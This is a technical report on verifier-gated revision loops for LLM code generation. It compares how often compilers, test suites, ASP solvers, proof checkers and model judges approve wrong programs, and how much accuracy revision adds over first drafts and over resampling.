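# Verifier-gated revision loops for LLM code generation: how much revision helps and how often approved outputs are wrong

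## How a verifier-gated revision loop works

In a verifier-gated revision loop, a large language model (LLM) writes a program, a tool such as a compiler or test suite checks it, and the model revises it until the tool approves it or the run reaches its limit on attempts. The loop automates what programmers do by hand when they compile code, read the error, fix the line and compile again. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) credits earlier methods, including Reflexion, Self-Refine and self-debugging, with establishing that such repeated feedback is useful.

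Users of a revision loop need to know how much revision improves accuracy and how often approved programs are wrong. The answers depend on what approved the programs and what happened to the attempts that were never approved. In this report, a draft is any program the model writes during a run, including the first. A revision is a draft written after an earlier draft fails to win approval. The gate is whatever decides whether to approve a draft and stop the loop. Feedback is the information returned to the model after a check, and the revision limit is the maximum number of revisions allowed in a run.

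With those terms the loop looks like this:

1. The model receives the task and writes the first draft.
2. The checker runs on the draft and produces a result, for example an error message, a failing test, a solution or a proof.
3. The gate approves or refuses the draft in the light of that result.
4. If the gate approves, the run stops and the draft becomes the output.
5. If the gate refuses and the run has already used its last revision, the run stops with no approved output.
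6. Otherwise the feedback goes to the model, the model writes a revision, and the procedure returns to step 2.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) gives a similar general definition of a repair loop: generate, validate and repair until the output is valid or the loop reaches its limit. Validation is a single step in that definition, as in most. Here it is split into steps 2 and 3 because the tool that produces the validation result need not be what makes the decision.

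A revision limit is easy to misread by one because it doesn't count the first draft. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) allowed ten revisions, so up to eleven drafts. Some systems also start over. In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (Sultan, Stern and Shahaf, 2025), the model gets up to five retries per run and up to three runs per geometry problem, each starting from scratch, so it can write more than a dozen drafts before the problem counts as a failure.

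### How a run can end

- The gate approves a draft. Only this ending yields an approved output, and the output can still be wrong.
- The run reaches its revision limit. The last draft may not compile, may run past the time allowed, may have no solution, or may run perfectly well and produce a result that the gate refuses. All four occurred in Ishay and Lee's experiments.
- The feedback gives out. *VeruSteer* (2026) describes repair runs for Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, that stop when the software cannot extract any error type from the verifier's messages, even if rounds remain.
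- The task proves uncheckable. In the system of Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecLoop*, a model writes a plain-language specification of an existing circuit design. If the original design does not compile, the checker has nothing to compare against and the run stops.
- The model gives up. The SpecLoop prompt instructs the model to return its previous specification unchanged and stop if it concludes that the fault lies in a later stage of the pipeline.
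- Something outside the loop fails: a lost connection, a crashed checker, an exhausted budget.

Only the first ending is an approval. A timeout on a single draft usually doesn't end the loop, since the loop can pass it to the model as feedback like any other error. A loop can also reach its limit without having changed the program in every round. In the runs that *VeruSteer* describes, a round in which the pipeline accepts no candidate still counts toward the limit, and the next round starts from the same program.

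### What approval establishes

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. A program that compiles is therefore well formed, but it may still be wrong. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of finding the largest element in an array of integers. A function that returns the first element would compile. On three sets of logic puzzles, Ishay and Lee counted 258 programs by four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) that were still wrong after revision. Only 18 of them failed to compile, so a loop with the compiler as its gate would have approved the other 240.

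A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program is correct on those inputs. Suppose a function that returns the largest number in an array keeps a running maximum but starts it at zero. It passes every test in which the array contains a positive number, but fails when all the numbers are negative. Security tests have the same limit. The loop in *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) stops as soon as the target security test passes and no functional test that used to pass now fails. A patch that blocks the tested attack but leaves a second route open would meet both conditions.

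A solver searches for values that satisfy all of a program's constraints at once. Finding them shows that the program's constraints have a solution, but not that they are the right constraints for the problem. Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues (2026), in *ALM–ASP*, give the example of a graph-colouring program, which should give each point of a network a colour so that no two neighbours match. The faulty version requires at most one colour per point instead of exactly one, so the solver may report a network with no colours at all as a solution. Similarly, in 127 of Ishay and Lee's 258 wrong programs, the solver found a solution that was wrong.

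A proof checker goes further than any of these because it covers every permitted input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification consisting of a precondition (what must hold of the input) and a postcondition (what must hold of the output), and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. A successful proof shows only that the code meets the stated specification, which may be weak. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as strong if the postcondition allows exactly one output for every input that meets the precondition, and weak if it allows more than one output for some such input.

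Their example is a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be zero or more. When Silva and colleagues replaced the whole body of the method with a line that sets the result to 0, Dafny still verified it, although the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462. They also describe a case from IronFleet, a real distributed system written in Dafny. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still verified.

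Of 3,910 verified methods that Silva and colleagues took from two benchmarks, 3,323 had weak specifications. Weak specifications are not always faulty. If a task asks for any position at which a number occurs, its specification should allow every correct position. Still, a gate that relies on a weak specification can approve a program that does not behave as intended. The risk grows when the model writes the specification as well as the code. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a model that does both and traced 60 of them to specifications weaker than the true one, often in programs that verified on their own. Because the sample contained only failures, it cannot show how often verified programs in general have this problem.

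Some loops avoid the specification problem by comparing the draft with a trusted original. In SpecLoop, a model rebuilds the circuit from the written specification, and an equivalence checker compares the result with the original circuit. Chang and colleagues contrast this with simulation, which tests a circuit only under the conditions someone thought to simulate. But the comparison can't detect a fault in the original circuit, because a faithful copy reproduces it. Loops that write new programs also rarely have an original to compare with.

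Finally, the gate can be a language model that takes the task, the program and the checker's result as input. Its approval is only the model's opinion. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues write that their judging model "does not guarantee correctness of the program". A wrong program can pass this gate when its output looks complete but breaks a condition the model overlooked, such as a seating plan that violates one request out of thirty. A model is still useful because it is the only one of these gates that uses the task in the user's own words. Compilers, solvers and proof checkers process only the formal text, and a test suite reflects the task only through the cases somebody wrote down.

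### Answer set programming in brief

The worked example below and much of the later evidence on error rates come from the study by Ishay and Lee. Its programs are written in answer set programming (ASP), which *What Is Answer Set Programming?* (Lifschitz, 2008) describes as a form of declarative programming for difficult search problems. In declarative programming, the programmer writes down what a solution must look like, and a solver searches for one.

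An ASP program consists of statements that end in a full stop. The simplest is a fact: `house(1..6).` declares six houses, numbered 1 to 6. A rule has a conclusion, the sign `:-` for "if", and conditions separated by commas. Potassco's *Getting started*, from the project that develops the most common ASP tools, offers this one:

`innocent(Suspect) :- motive(Suspect), not guilty(Suspect).`

A suspect with a motive counts as innocent unless the program contains grounds for guilt. Here `not` means "this cannot be derived", which is weaker than "this is false". Adding a fact that establishes guilt removes the conclusion of innocence. Logics in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion are called nonmonotonic, and this property is Ishay and Lee's main reason for choosing ASP over more familiar solver languages.

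A constraint is a rule without a conclusion. It forbids whatever its conditions describe, so `:- not works_as(1, lawyer).` rules out every candidate solution in which the lawyer does not live in house 1. A choice rule, written with curly brackets, creates candidates; the puzzle below contains an example. An answer set is a collection of statements that obeys all the rules and constraints and contains only statements that the program supports. A program can have one answer set, many, or none.

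Both ASP systems discussed here use the solver clingo. It prints SATISFIABLE and an answer set if it finds one, and UNSATISFIABLE if none exists. According to Potassco, it computes only one answer set by default. Its summary line then reads "Models: 1+", meaning it found one and did not search for more.

### The six-house puzzle

In an appendix, Ishay and Lee print a full run of their system on a logic grid puzzle. The task is to work out who lives in each of six houses in a row. Each house is a different type, and each occupant has a different nationality, cigarette brand, favourite genre of fiction, item of clothing and occupation. There are twenty-five clues, such as "The lawyer is in house number 1" and "The astronaut is directly to left of the person in the apartment".

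The model's first draft lists the houses and the possible attributes, translates the clues into constraints one by one, and creates candidates with a choice rule for each category. The one for occupations is:

`{ works_as(H, O) : house(H) } = 1 :- occupation(O).`

The rule assigns each occupation O to exactly one house H. Clingo ran the program, reported SATISFIABLE and printed an answer set. In it, house 1 belongs to someone who is both an architect and a lawyer, house 2 has an astronaut who is also a magician, and houses 4 and 6 have no occupation. House 3 is a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin at the same time.

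Yet all 25 clues hold in this answer set. For example, the lawyer lives in house 1, and the astronaut in house 2 is directly to the left of the apartment in house 3. The draft left out half of the puzzle's opening statement. Its choice rule assigns each occupation to one house but allows two occupations to share a house. Under that rule, six occupations can be assigned to six houses in 6⁶ = 46,656 ways, but only 6! = 720 of them give every house exactly one occupation.

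Clingo's output then went back to the model, together with the puzzle and the draft. The model did not approve. It wrote a revision that adds a second choice rule to each category, for occupations this one:

`{ works_as(H, O) : occupation(O) } = 1 :- house(H).`

One rule assigns exactly one occupation to each house. Together with the other rule, it matches houses and occupations one to one. The appendix shows the new rules in the revised program, but its separate list of "missing rules" repeats the old ones by mistake. Ishay and Lee think the doubled attributes likely prompted the revision, though the model output the new program without an explanation.

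Clingo ran the second draft and again reported SATISFIABLE with "Models: 1+". It printed an answer set with one architect in house 3, one lawyer in house 1, and so on. The model approved this draft on its third call, so the run used two drafts and one revision.

A gate that looked only for the word SATISFIABLE would have stopped at the first draft and approved a house with four types. The correct solution obeys every rule in that draft, so the draft had at least two answer sets, the correct one and the wrong one that clingo happened to print. Puzzles of this type normally have a single solution, so requesting two answer sets instead of one would have shown that the rules were too loose, without using a language model. This check works only when the number of solutions is known beforehand.

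### Who makes the decision

In Ishay and Lee's system, the model chooses between two operations. UPDATE writes a complete new program, and PASS accepts the current answer set. The prompt reserves PASS for cases in which the model is "absolutely sure the output is correct". Only UPDATE is available on the first call, because there is nothing to accept yet. The model's input includes clingo's report, but no step in the published procedure automatically accepts or rejects the output based on that report, and the prompt allows the model to ignore clingo's error messages if the proposed solution is correct.

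The solver supplies evidence, but the gate is the language model, which also wrote the program. Ishay and Lee's figure for how often a PASS was wrong therefore measures the model's judgement of clingo's output. A PASS can be wrong even when clingo makes no error, because clingo can correctly solve a program that describes a different puzzle. The rate can also change from one model to the next while the solver stays the same.

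In Sultan and colleagues' geometry loop, by contrast, a symbolic verifier alone approves or rejects each proof. The verifier, built around the widely used constraint solver Z3, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones and whether the steps determine the answer. If it finds a fault, it returns the first one, which is one of three types: a malformed use of a theorem, a theorem whose premises the proof has not yet established, or a proof without errors that fails to reach its goal. Swapping the model changes how many proofs pass but not the standard for approval.

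ALM-ASP, the system of Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues, also leaves the decision to a language model, but splits the work between two roles. A Modeler writes and edits the ASP program. A Validator, which can read and run the program but not change it, then accepts it or sends back criticism, for at most five rounds. The Modeler keeps its memory between rounds, while the Validator starts each round without seeing the reasoning behind the draft. Both roles used GPT-5 in the experiments, so the separation removes the shared history but not any blind spots that come from training. In SpecLoop, only the equivalence checker can approve, but the model can end the run by declining to revise.

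Two papers can both report a loop "with solver feedback" and mean different things by an approved output, because the gate may be the tool or the model. The stopping condition shows which one it is, since it refers either to the tool's return value or to something the model writes, such as PASS.

### Approval set against correctness

The verifier can approve a draft that is wrong, so measuring correctness requires a reference check, a separate and stricter test that scores outputs after the loop has ended. For a logic puzzle, this can be a comparison with the known solution. The reference check has to stay outside the loop because a test that the model has revised against can no longer show which errors the verifier missed.

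A gate can reject correct outputs as well as approve wrong ones. A proof checker can reject a correct program because it fails to find a proof that exists. SpecLoop can reject a sound specification because the model rebuilt the circuit badly. Strict gates can also reject correct programs. Clover, a system by Sun and colleagues, approves a Dafny program only if it passes six consistency checks between the code, its formal specification and its plain-language description. On a set of textbook-level programs, it rejected all the deliberately incorrect ones and about 13% of the correct ones.

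The table's first two rows count drafts, each of which the gate either approved or refused. The last row counts runs instead, because a run that ends without approval may have produced several refused drafts, or none that the gate could check.

| | Right by the reference check | Wrong by the reference check |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate approved the draft** | Correct approval: the second six-house program | False accept: the ladder program that always returns 0 |
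| **Gate refused the draft** | False rejection: a sound specification that the model rebuilt badly | Correct refusal: the first six-house program |
| **Run ended without approval (counted separately)** | Non-approval with a right draft among those refused | Non-approval with only wrong drafts, or none that the gate could judge |

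## How much accuracy revision adds and how many revisions models use

Researchers measure what revision adds by scoring the first drafts and the final outputs with the same reference check. The difference is the gain, usually stated in percentage points. A large gain can mean that the model revises well or that its first drafts were unusually bad, so the gain means little without the first-draft score.

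### Five models on 1,000 logic problems

Ishay and Lee measured the gain for five models in November and December 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. All except V3 are reasoning models. They used the system that solved the six-house puzzle and allowed up to ten revisions per run and 80 seconds for clingo on each program. The prompt included a guide to ASP about 2,600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

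The problems came from seven task sets. The scores below are averages over the five models.

| Task set | Problems | First drafts correct | Correct with revision | Mean revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZL-XL: large logic grid puzzles | 100 | 49.8% | 88.5% | 1.09 |
| ZL-XXL: grid puzzles of up to 12 × 12 | 100 | 38.0% | 71.3% | 2.28 |
| SudokuBench: Sudoku with unusual extra rules | 100 | 31.6% | 59.8% | 3.51 |
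| Mystery Blocksworld: planning problems in deliberately obscure wording | 100 | 44.0% | 72.6% | 2.64 |
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical: does a conclusion hold in every answer set? | 200 | 80.7% | 90.5% | 1.36 |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous: does it hold in at least one? | 200 | 80.3% | 81.0% | 1.56 |
| BoardgameQA: contradictory rules with stated priorities | 200 | 57.6% | 82.4% | 2.80 |

Results varied more between models than between tasks. The next table weights each task set equally. Its fifth column shows the gain divided by the share of first drafts that were wrong, which is the fraction of the possible improvement each model achieved.

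| Model | First drafts correct | Correct with revision | Gain in points | Share of possible gain | Mean revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 10.2 | 63% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 21.8 | 62% | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 45.7 | 72% | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 25.6 | 59% | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 13.5 | 20% | 5.43 |
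| Average | 54.6% | 78.0% | 23.4 | 52% | 2.18 |

DeepSeek V3 gained more points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because it had more room to improve. It achieved a fifth of its possible improvement and used twelve times as many revisions as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the benefit of using a solver came from revision. When the models answered the problems directly, without writing a program, they averaged 51.3%. First-draft programs raised that by about three points, and revision added another 23. o4-mini's score fell from 63.4% with direct answers to 36.6% with first-draft programs.

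The guide in the prompt also accounts for much of o4-mini's 45.7-point gain. When Ishay and Lee repeated the experiment without it, o4-mini went from 52.4% to 79.4%, a gain of 27.0 points. With the guide, its first drafts scored almost 16 points lower and its final answers three points higher. On the skeptical questions, the guide lowered its first-draft score from 93.0% to 58.0%. A prompt that causes first-draft errors the model can later fix makes revision look more effective than it is.

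### When revision lowers accuracy

On the credulous questions, revision made three models less accurate, which contradicts Ishay and Lee's description of the loop as universally beneficial. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%, DeepSeek R1 from 76.5% to 73.5% and DeepSeek V3 from 71.0% to 55.3%. The average still rose slightly because o4-mini improved from 59.5% to 84.0%. Without the guide, revision made o4-mini, R1 and V3 less accurate, and the average fell from 87.4% to 84.3%.

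Some of this may be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about seven fewer problems out of 200 with revision. The scores with revision are means of three trials, while the first-draft scores seem to come from a single trial, since nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of problems. DeepSeek V3 solved about 31 fewer problems, too large a drop to be explained by variation between trials, which had a standard deviation of 1.25 points.

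Revision lowers accuracy when the gate rejects a correct draft and the model replaces it with a wrong one or never gets another draft approved. This system doesn't prevent that, because the model can rewrite a correct program whenever it rejects clingo's answer. The risk is greatest when most first drafts are already correct, because revision can then break many programs but fix only a few.

### What revision repairs

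Ishay and Lee also sorted the wrong programs by type of fault for the two sets of grid puzzles and SudokuBench. The counts below cover 1,200 programs, 300 from each of the four reasoning models. They come from runs with a longer guide of about 22,000 tokens, so they do not exactly match the accuracy figures above.

| Fault | First drafts | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not compile | 360 | 18 |
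| Program exceeds the 80-second limit | 17 | 9 |
| Program has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Program runs but gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| All wrong programs | 610 | 258 |

Syntax errors almost disappeared, while programs with wrong solutions became slightly more common, because the model receives different feedback after each kind of failure. When a program does not compile, clingo returns an error message and no solution. This clearly shows that the program failed, and the message usually gives the model something specific to fix.

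A wrong solution produces no such warning. Clingo still reports SATISFIABLE, as in the six-house puzzle, and the model has to compare the answer with the original puzzle to notice the error. If it misses the error, it approves the program and the run ends with the error uncorrected.

Syntax errors can also hide other faults. A program with a missing bracket and a missing constraint counts as a syntax error at first. Once the model adds the bracket, the program runs and gives a wrong solution. Ishay and Lee think this likely caused the rise from 117 to 127.

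The total combines opposite changes in different models. For o4-mini, the number of programs that did not compile fell from 162 to 5, while the number of wrong solutions rose from 12 to 41. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made few syntax errors before revision, wrong solutions fell from 39 to 18. The change in wrong solutions also varied by task. Across the four models, they fell from 27 to 4 on ZL-XL but rose from 36 to 65 on SudokuBench. Revision can therefore remove silent errors if the model is able to check the answer.

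A program without a solution is clearly wrong, because every puzzle of this kind has one. The fault is hard to locate, though, because Clingo's output is UNSATISFIABLE, with no answer set to inspect and no indication of which constraints conflict. These faults fell only from 116 to 104. Ishay and Lee suggest adding a tool that extracts an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but they did not test one.

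### Python problems with a test suite

A test suite exposes some silent errors, because a wrong output fails a test. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, studied this kind of loop, with the test suite as the gate, using seven models and two standard sets of Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and a cleaned-up version of MBPP (257). A model whose code failed could revise it up to four times, each time receiving the problem, its previous draft and the error message.

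The table shows the percentage of problems that the first drafts solved, the percentage points that each revision added, and the final percentage.

| Model | First draft | 1st revision | 2nd revision | 3rd revision | 4th revision | Final score | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval** | | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | +6.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 76.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | +6.7 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.6 | 93.3 | 10.4 |
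| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | +9.1 | +2.4 | +1.8 | +0.6 | 89.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | +4.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 | 93.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | +2.4 | +1.8 | +0.6 | 0 | 92.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | +9.1 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 96.3 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | +9.8 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +0.6 | 90.2 | 17.1 |
| **MBPP** | | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | +11.3 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +0.8 | 71.6 | 16.0 |
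| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | +18.7 | +3.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 90.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65.4 | +12.1 | +3.1 | +2.3 | +0.4 | 83.3 | 17.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | +13.6 | +3.1 | +3.1 | +0.8 | 92.6 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | +10.9 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +0.4 | 88.3 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | +23.0 | +5.1 | +1.6 | +0.4 | 93.8 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | +18.7 | +3.9 | +3.1 | 0 | 92.2 | 25.7 |

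Every model improved on both sets, and the first revision always added the most. A run stops as soon as the tests pass, and the same tests decide whether the program counts as correct, so revision can't lower these scores and false accepts don't show up in them.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 9.8 points on HumanEval, or 16 problems. Llama failed 54 problems on its first drafts and repaired 30% of them, while Gemini failed 22 and repaired 73%.

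Repair rates also varied with the type of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program refers to something it never defined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but fails a test. A name error identifies the missing variable or function, whereas a failed test gives little information about the cause. On MBPP, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors, and Arimbur suggests that faults in logic are easier to diagnose in its shorter problems.

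More detailed test feedback does not remove this difference. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) tested models on problems from the programming site LeetCode and gave them the failing test case with its expected and actual outputs. The models still corrected syntax and runtime errors far more easily than faults in the logic or the algorithm. Reasoning models used the feedback much better than other models. Three of the four models, o4-mini, R1 and V3, also appear in the ASP study, where V3 likewise benefited least.

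The wording of the revision request may also matter. In a separate test with two revisions, Arimbur asked models to work out the cause of an error before fixing it. Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points with this prompt and 6.7 with one that supplied only the error message. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.6 and 9.8 points. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the 70B model's first-draft score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across runs with the same first-draft prompt.

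### When the gain comes from a faulty pipeline

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but part of it reflects errors in extracting code from the model's first drafts. Its responses mixed reasoning with code, and the extraction software sometimes failed to separate the two, which lowered the first-draft score to 73.2%. When the software extracted the code from a later response correctly, the problem counted as repaired, even if the first program had been correct.

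An extra run with Qwen3 32B gives an idea of the size of this effect. Arimbur had switched off the model's reasoning mode for the main experiment, then tested it separately on HumanEval:

| Qwen3 32B | First draft | Final score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 |
| Reasoning on | 75.0% | 89.0% | 14.0 |

With reasoning on, the gain from revision nearly tripled but the final score was lower, so ranking the two settings by gain would favor the worse one. Long passages of reasoning had ended up in the extracted code and caused syntax errors.

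Output format may have had a similar effect in a trial on 50 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none on its first drafts and 16% after revision. Arimbur attributes the initial score of zero to the difficulty of the problems and to their requirements for reading input and printing output. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain it, because Llama 3.1 8B, which did much worse than Gemini on the other two sets, solved 10% on its first drafts.

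If many failed first drafts contain stray text or use the wrong output format, better extraction or a clearer prompt could improve accuracy as much as revision does. Reading a sample of the failed drafts is a practical way to check this before attributing the gain to revision.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have replaced all five models in the ASP study and all seven in the Python study, so the scores in those studies do not describe what current models can do. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, November 2026) provides more recent evidence, but it tested models on writing proofs instead of programs. In each of its 200 tasks, the model had to prove that two short programs behave identically. The tasks used two small languages with unfamiliar symbols, and one of the languages also reverses the meaning of conditions in branches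 and loops.

A verifier checked each step of the proof, and the solver cvc5 checked the logical claims connecting the steps and any assumptions the model had left unproved. The table compares the model's first response with the result after feedback.

| Model | First response accepted | Accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 94.0% | over 97% |
| Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.0% | 79.5% |
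| GPT-6-Luna | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.0% | about 50% |
| All five | 56.4% | 79.7% |

Feedback still helps newer models, but some of the gain for Opus 5.5 may come from repairs to malformed responses, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on HumanEval. Of Opus's 200 first responses, 58 were malformed. Opus had 86 more accepted proofs after revision, so format repairs could account for up to 58 of them, and at least 28 must have come from changes to the proof itself.

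The rise from 56.4% to 79.7% is the effect of the whole procedure, which included more than revision. The model could first correct responses that the software was unable to read. It then tried to prove its own assumptions as separate, smaller tasks, and finally revised the whole proof up to twice. Wang and colleagues scored the best of the resulting proofs.

Recovery again depended on the type of failure. Wang and colleagues classified each rejected proof by the first check it failed:

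- an invalid derivation step: 125 of 159 recovered (79%)
- a response the software could not read: 126 of 170 (74%)
- a failed check on an individual claim: 35 of 61 (57%)
- a proof of the wrong goal: 17 of 46 (37%)

These figures also imply that some proofs got worse. The models recovered 303 of the 436 proofs that failed at first. Adding the 564 that passed immediately gives 867 accepted proofs, but the final total was 797, so about 70 proofs that passed at first must have failed later. A likely cause is the step in which the model replaces its assumptions with new sub-proofs. The procedure inserts these before checking them, which Wang and colleagues note can introduce errors. A system can avoid such losses by checking the first response and keeping it if it passes.

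Revision can raise accuracy by making a model more consistent on tasks it can already solve. This was the main effect in *CAPRI* (2026), which compared single and repeated attempts at repairing proofs in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The model tried each of 12 tasks three times under each condition. Repeated attempts turned nine failures into successes and no successes into failures. Success became more frequent on six tasks and stayed the same on the other six. A benchmark that runs each task only once cannot distinguish greater consistency from an ability to solve new kinds of problems.

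### How to read a mean revision count

The mean revision count understates how many revisions a model needs when some runs stop at the revision limit. If the limit is ten, such a run counts as ten revisions, although the model might have needed twelve or fifty, or might never have succeeded.

On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B solved 126 problems with 25 revisions in total and failed the other 38 after four revisions each. The failed problems therefore accounted for 152 of its 177 revisions.

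| Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval | Runs | Revisions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 126 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Stopped at the limit | 38 | 152 | 4.00 |
| All runs | 164 | 177 | 1.08 |

The overall mean of 1.08 revisions is not typical of either approved runs or runs that never succeeded. Most approved runs needed no revision, and 86% of the revisions went into runs that never succeeded. If the limit had been eight revisions and the extra ones had solved nothing, the overall mean would have risen to 2.01 with no change in the model's ability. Means from studies with different limits are therefore not directly comparable.

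The same split helps to explain DeepSeek V3's mean of 5.43 in the ASP study. Of its 1,000 runs, 333 ended without approval. If all of these used the full ten revisions, the approved runs averaged only about three. A run also ends when the model approves a wrong program, so this average doesn't measure how many revisions V3 needed to write a correct one, and a model that approves too readily will have a low mean.

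Ishay and Lee call their limit of ten revisions "more than sufficient" and report an average of 2.18, but an average well below the limit does not show that few runs reached it. This average also combines very different models. The four reasoning models averaged 1.37 revisions, and V3 alone accounts for half of the sum used to calculate the overall average.

*A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), which tests whether models can repair failed software builds, averages the number of revisions only over successful repairs. This avoids the distortion from the revision limit but leaves out the hardest cases. A model that repairs only easy builds can appear to need fewer revisions than one that also repairs difficult ones, so readers need the success rate to interpret the average.

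Zhang and Kothari instead use the median number of drafts. With a limit of ten drafts, a problem solved on the third draft scores 3 and an unsolved problem scores 11. If the model solves more than half of the problems, the exact score for the unsolved ones does not affect the median. If it solves fewer than half, the median is 11, which means only "more than ten". Their count includes the first draft, so a median of 3 means two revisions.

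The most useful record for anyone running a loop is how many runs were approved after each number of revisions, including zero, and how many ended without approval. All of these averages can be calculated from those counts. Estimating cost requires a separate count of model calls. In the ASP system, even a run with no revisions takes three calls: one to write the program, one to approve the result and one to put the solution into plain language.

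## Whether the feedback helps or only the extra attempt

A loop that can write ten drafts will usually beat a single draft even if its feedback is useless. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. If every draft had an independent 20% chance of being correct, ten drafts would include a correct one 89% of the time. The gains in the previous section are differences between final outputs and first drafts, so they include this effect.

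To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, a tester needs a second loop with the same gate and the same number of attempts. This loop uses resampling, so after each failure the model receives only the original prompt, without the failed draft or any feedback. If revision does better than resampling, the advantage must come from the draft or the feedback.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared revision with generating the same total number of fresh programs, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python problems. The result depended on how that total was divided between first drafts and revisions. On APPS, a collection of problems from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems with ten first drafts, each revised once, as it did with fresh programs alone. With two first drafts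 and ten revisions of each, it solved 0.97 times as many.

These figures suggest that a loop that uses its whole budget to write and revise one draft is the weaker choice. The experiment doesn't match such a loop exactly, because all ten revisions started from the same draft, whereas each revision in a loop starts from the one before. Olausson and colleagues also found it hard to predict when revision would do better than a fresh draft. On easier tasks, strong models revise more successfully, but a fresh draft is also more likely to be correct.

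### Four arms at equal budget

A revision prompt adds at least two things to the original task: the failed draft and information about why it failed. A comparison with resampling alone does not show which of them matters. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated them with four arms, the conditions that an experiment compares:

| Arm | What the model receives on a retry | What a comparison with the row above measures |
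|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The original task only | |
| Bare notice | The task, the failed draft and a statement that it was incorrect | The effect of seeing the failed draft |
| Feedback | The same draft with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value | The value of the test information |
| Reflection | The same feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing first | The value of written reasoning |

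Verma ran the experiment in July 2026 on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python tasks with many more tests than the original MBPP. The models were the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model family for programming. All four arms started from the same first drafts, and each failed task got up to eight retries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with output tokens in brackets.

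| Model | First draft | Resampling | Bare notice | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% (63k) | 68.8% (90k) | 68.8% (129k) | 68.8% (345k) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% (76k) | 70.9% (89k) | 73.5% (84k) | 74.3% (284k) |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% (49k) | 80.2% (59k) | 81.0% (55k) | 82.8% (122k) |

With the 1.5B model, all three arms that showed the failed draft scored 6.1 points below resampling, a difference of 23 tasks that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). With the 3B model, the bare notice scored 6.9 points below resampling. At 7B the four arms did not differ significantly, and reflection solved three more tasks than resampling.

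Feedback with test information scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than the bare notice at the three model sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The information may still help. The 2.6 points at 3B correspond to about ten tasks, and a larger experiment might confirm a benefit of that size.

For the 1.5B model, whether feedback appears to help depends on the baseline. Feedback raised the model's score from 56.6% to 68.8%, a gain of 12.2 points over no retry. Resampling, starting from the same first drafts, raised it by 18.3 points, so feedback did 6.1 points worse than resampling.

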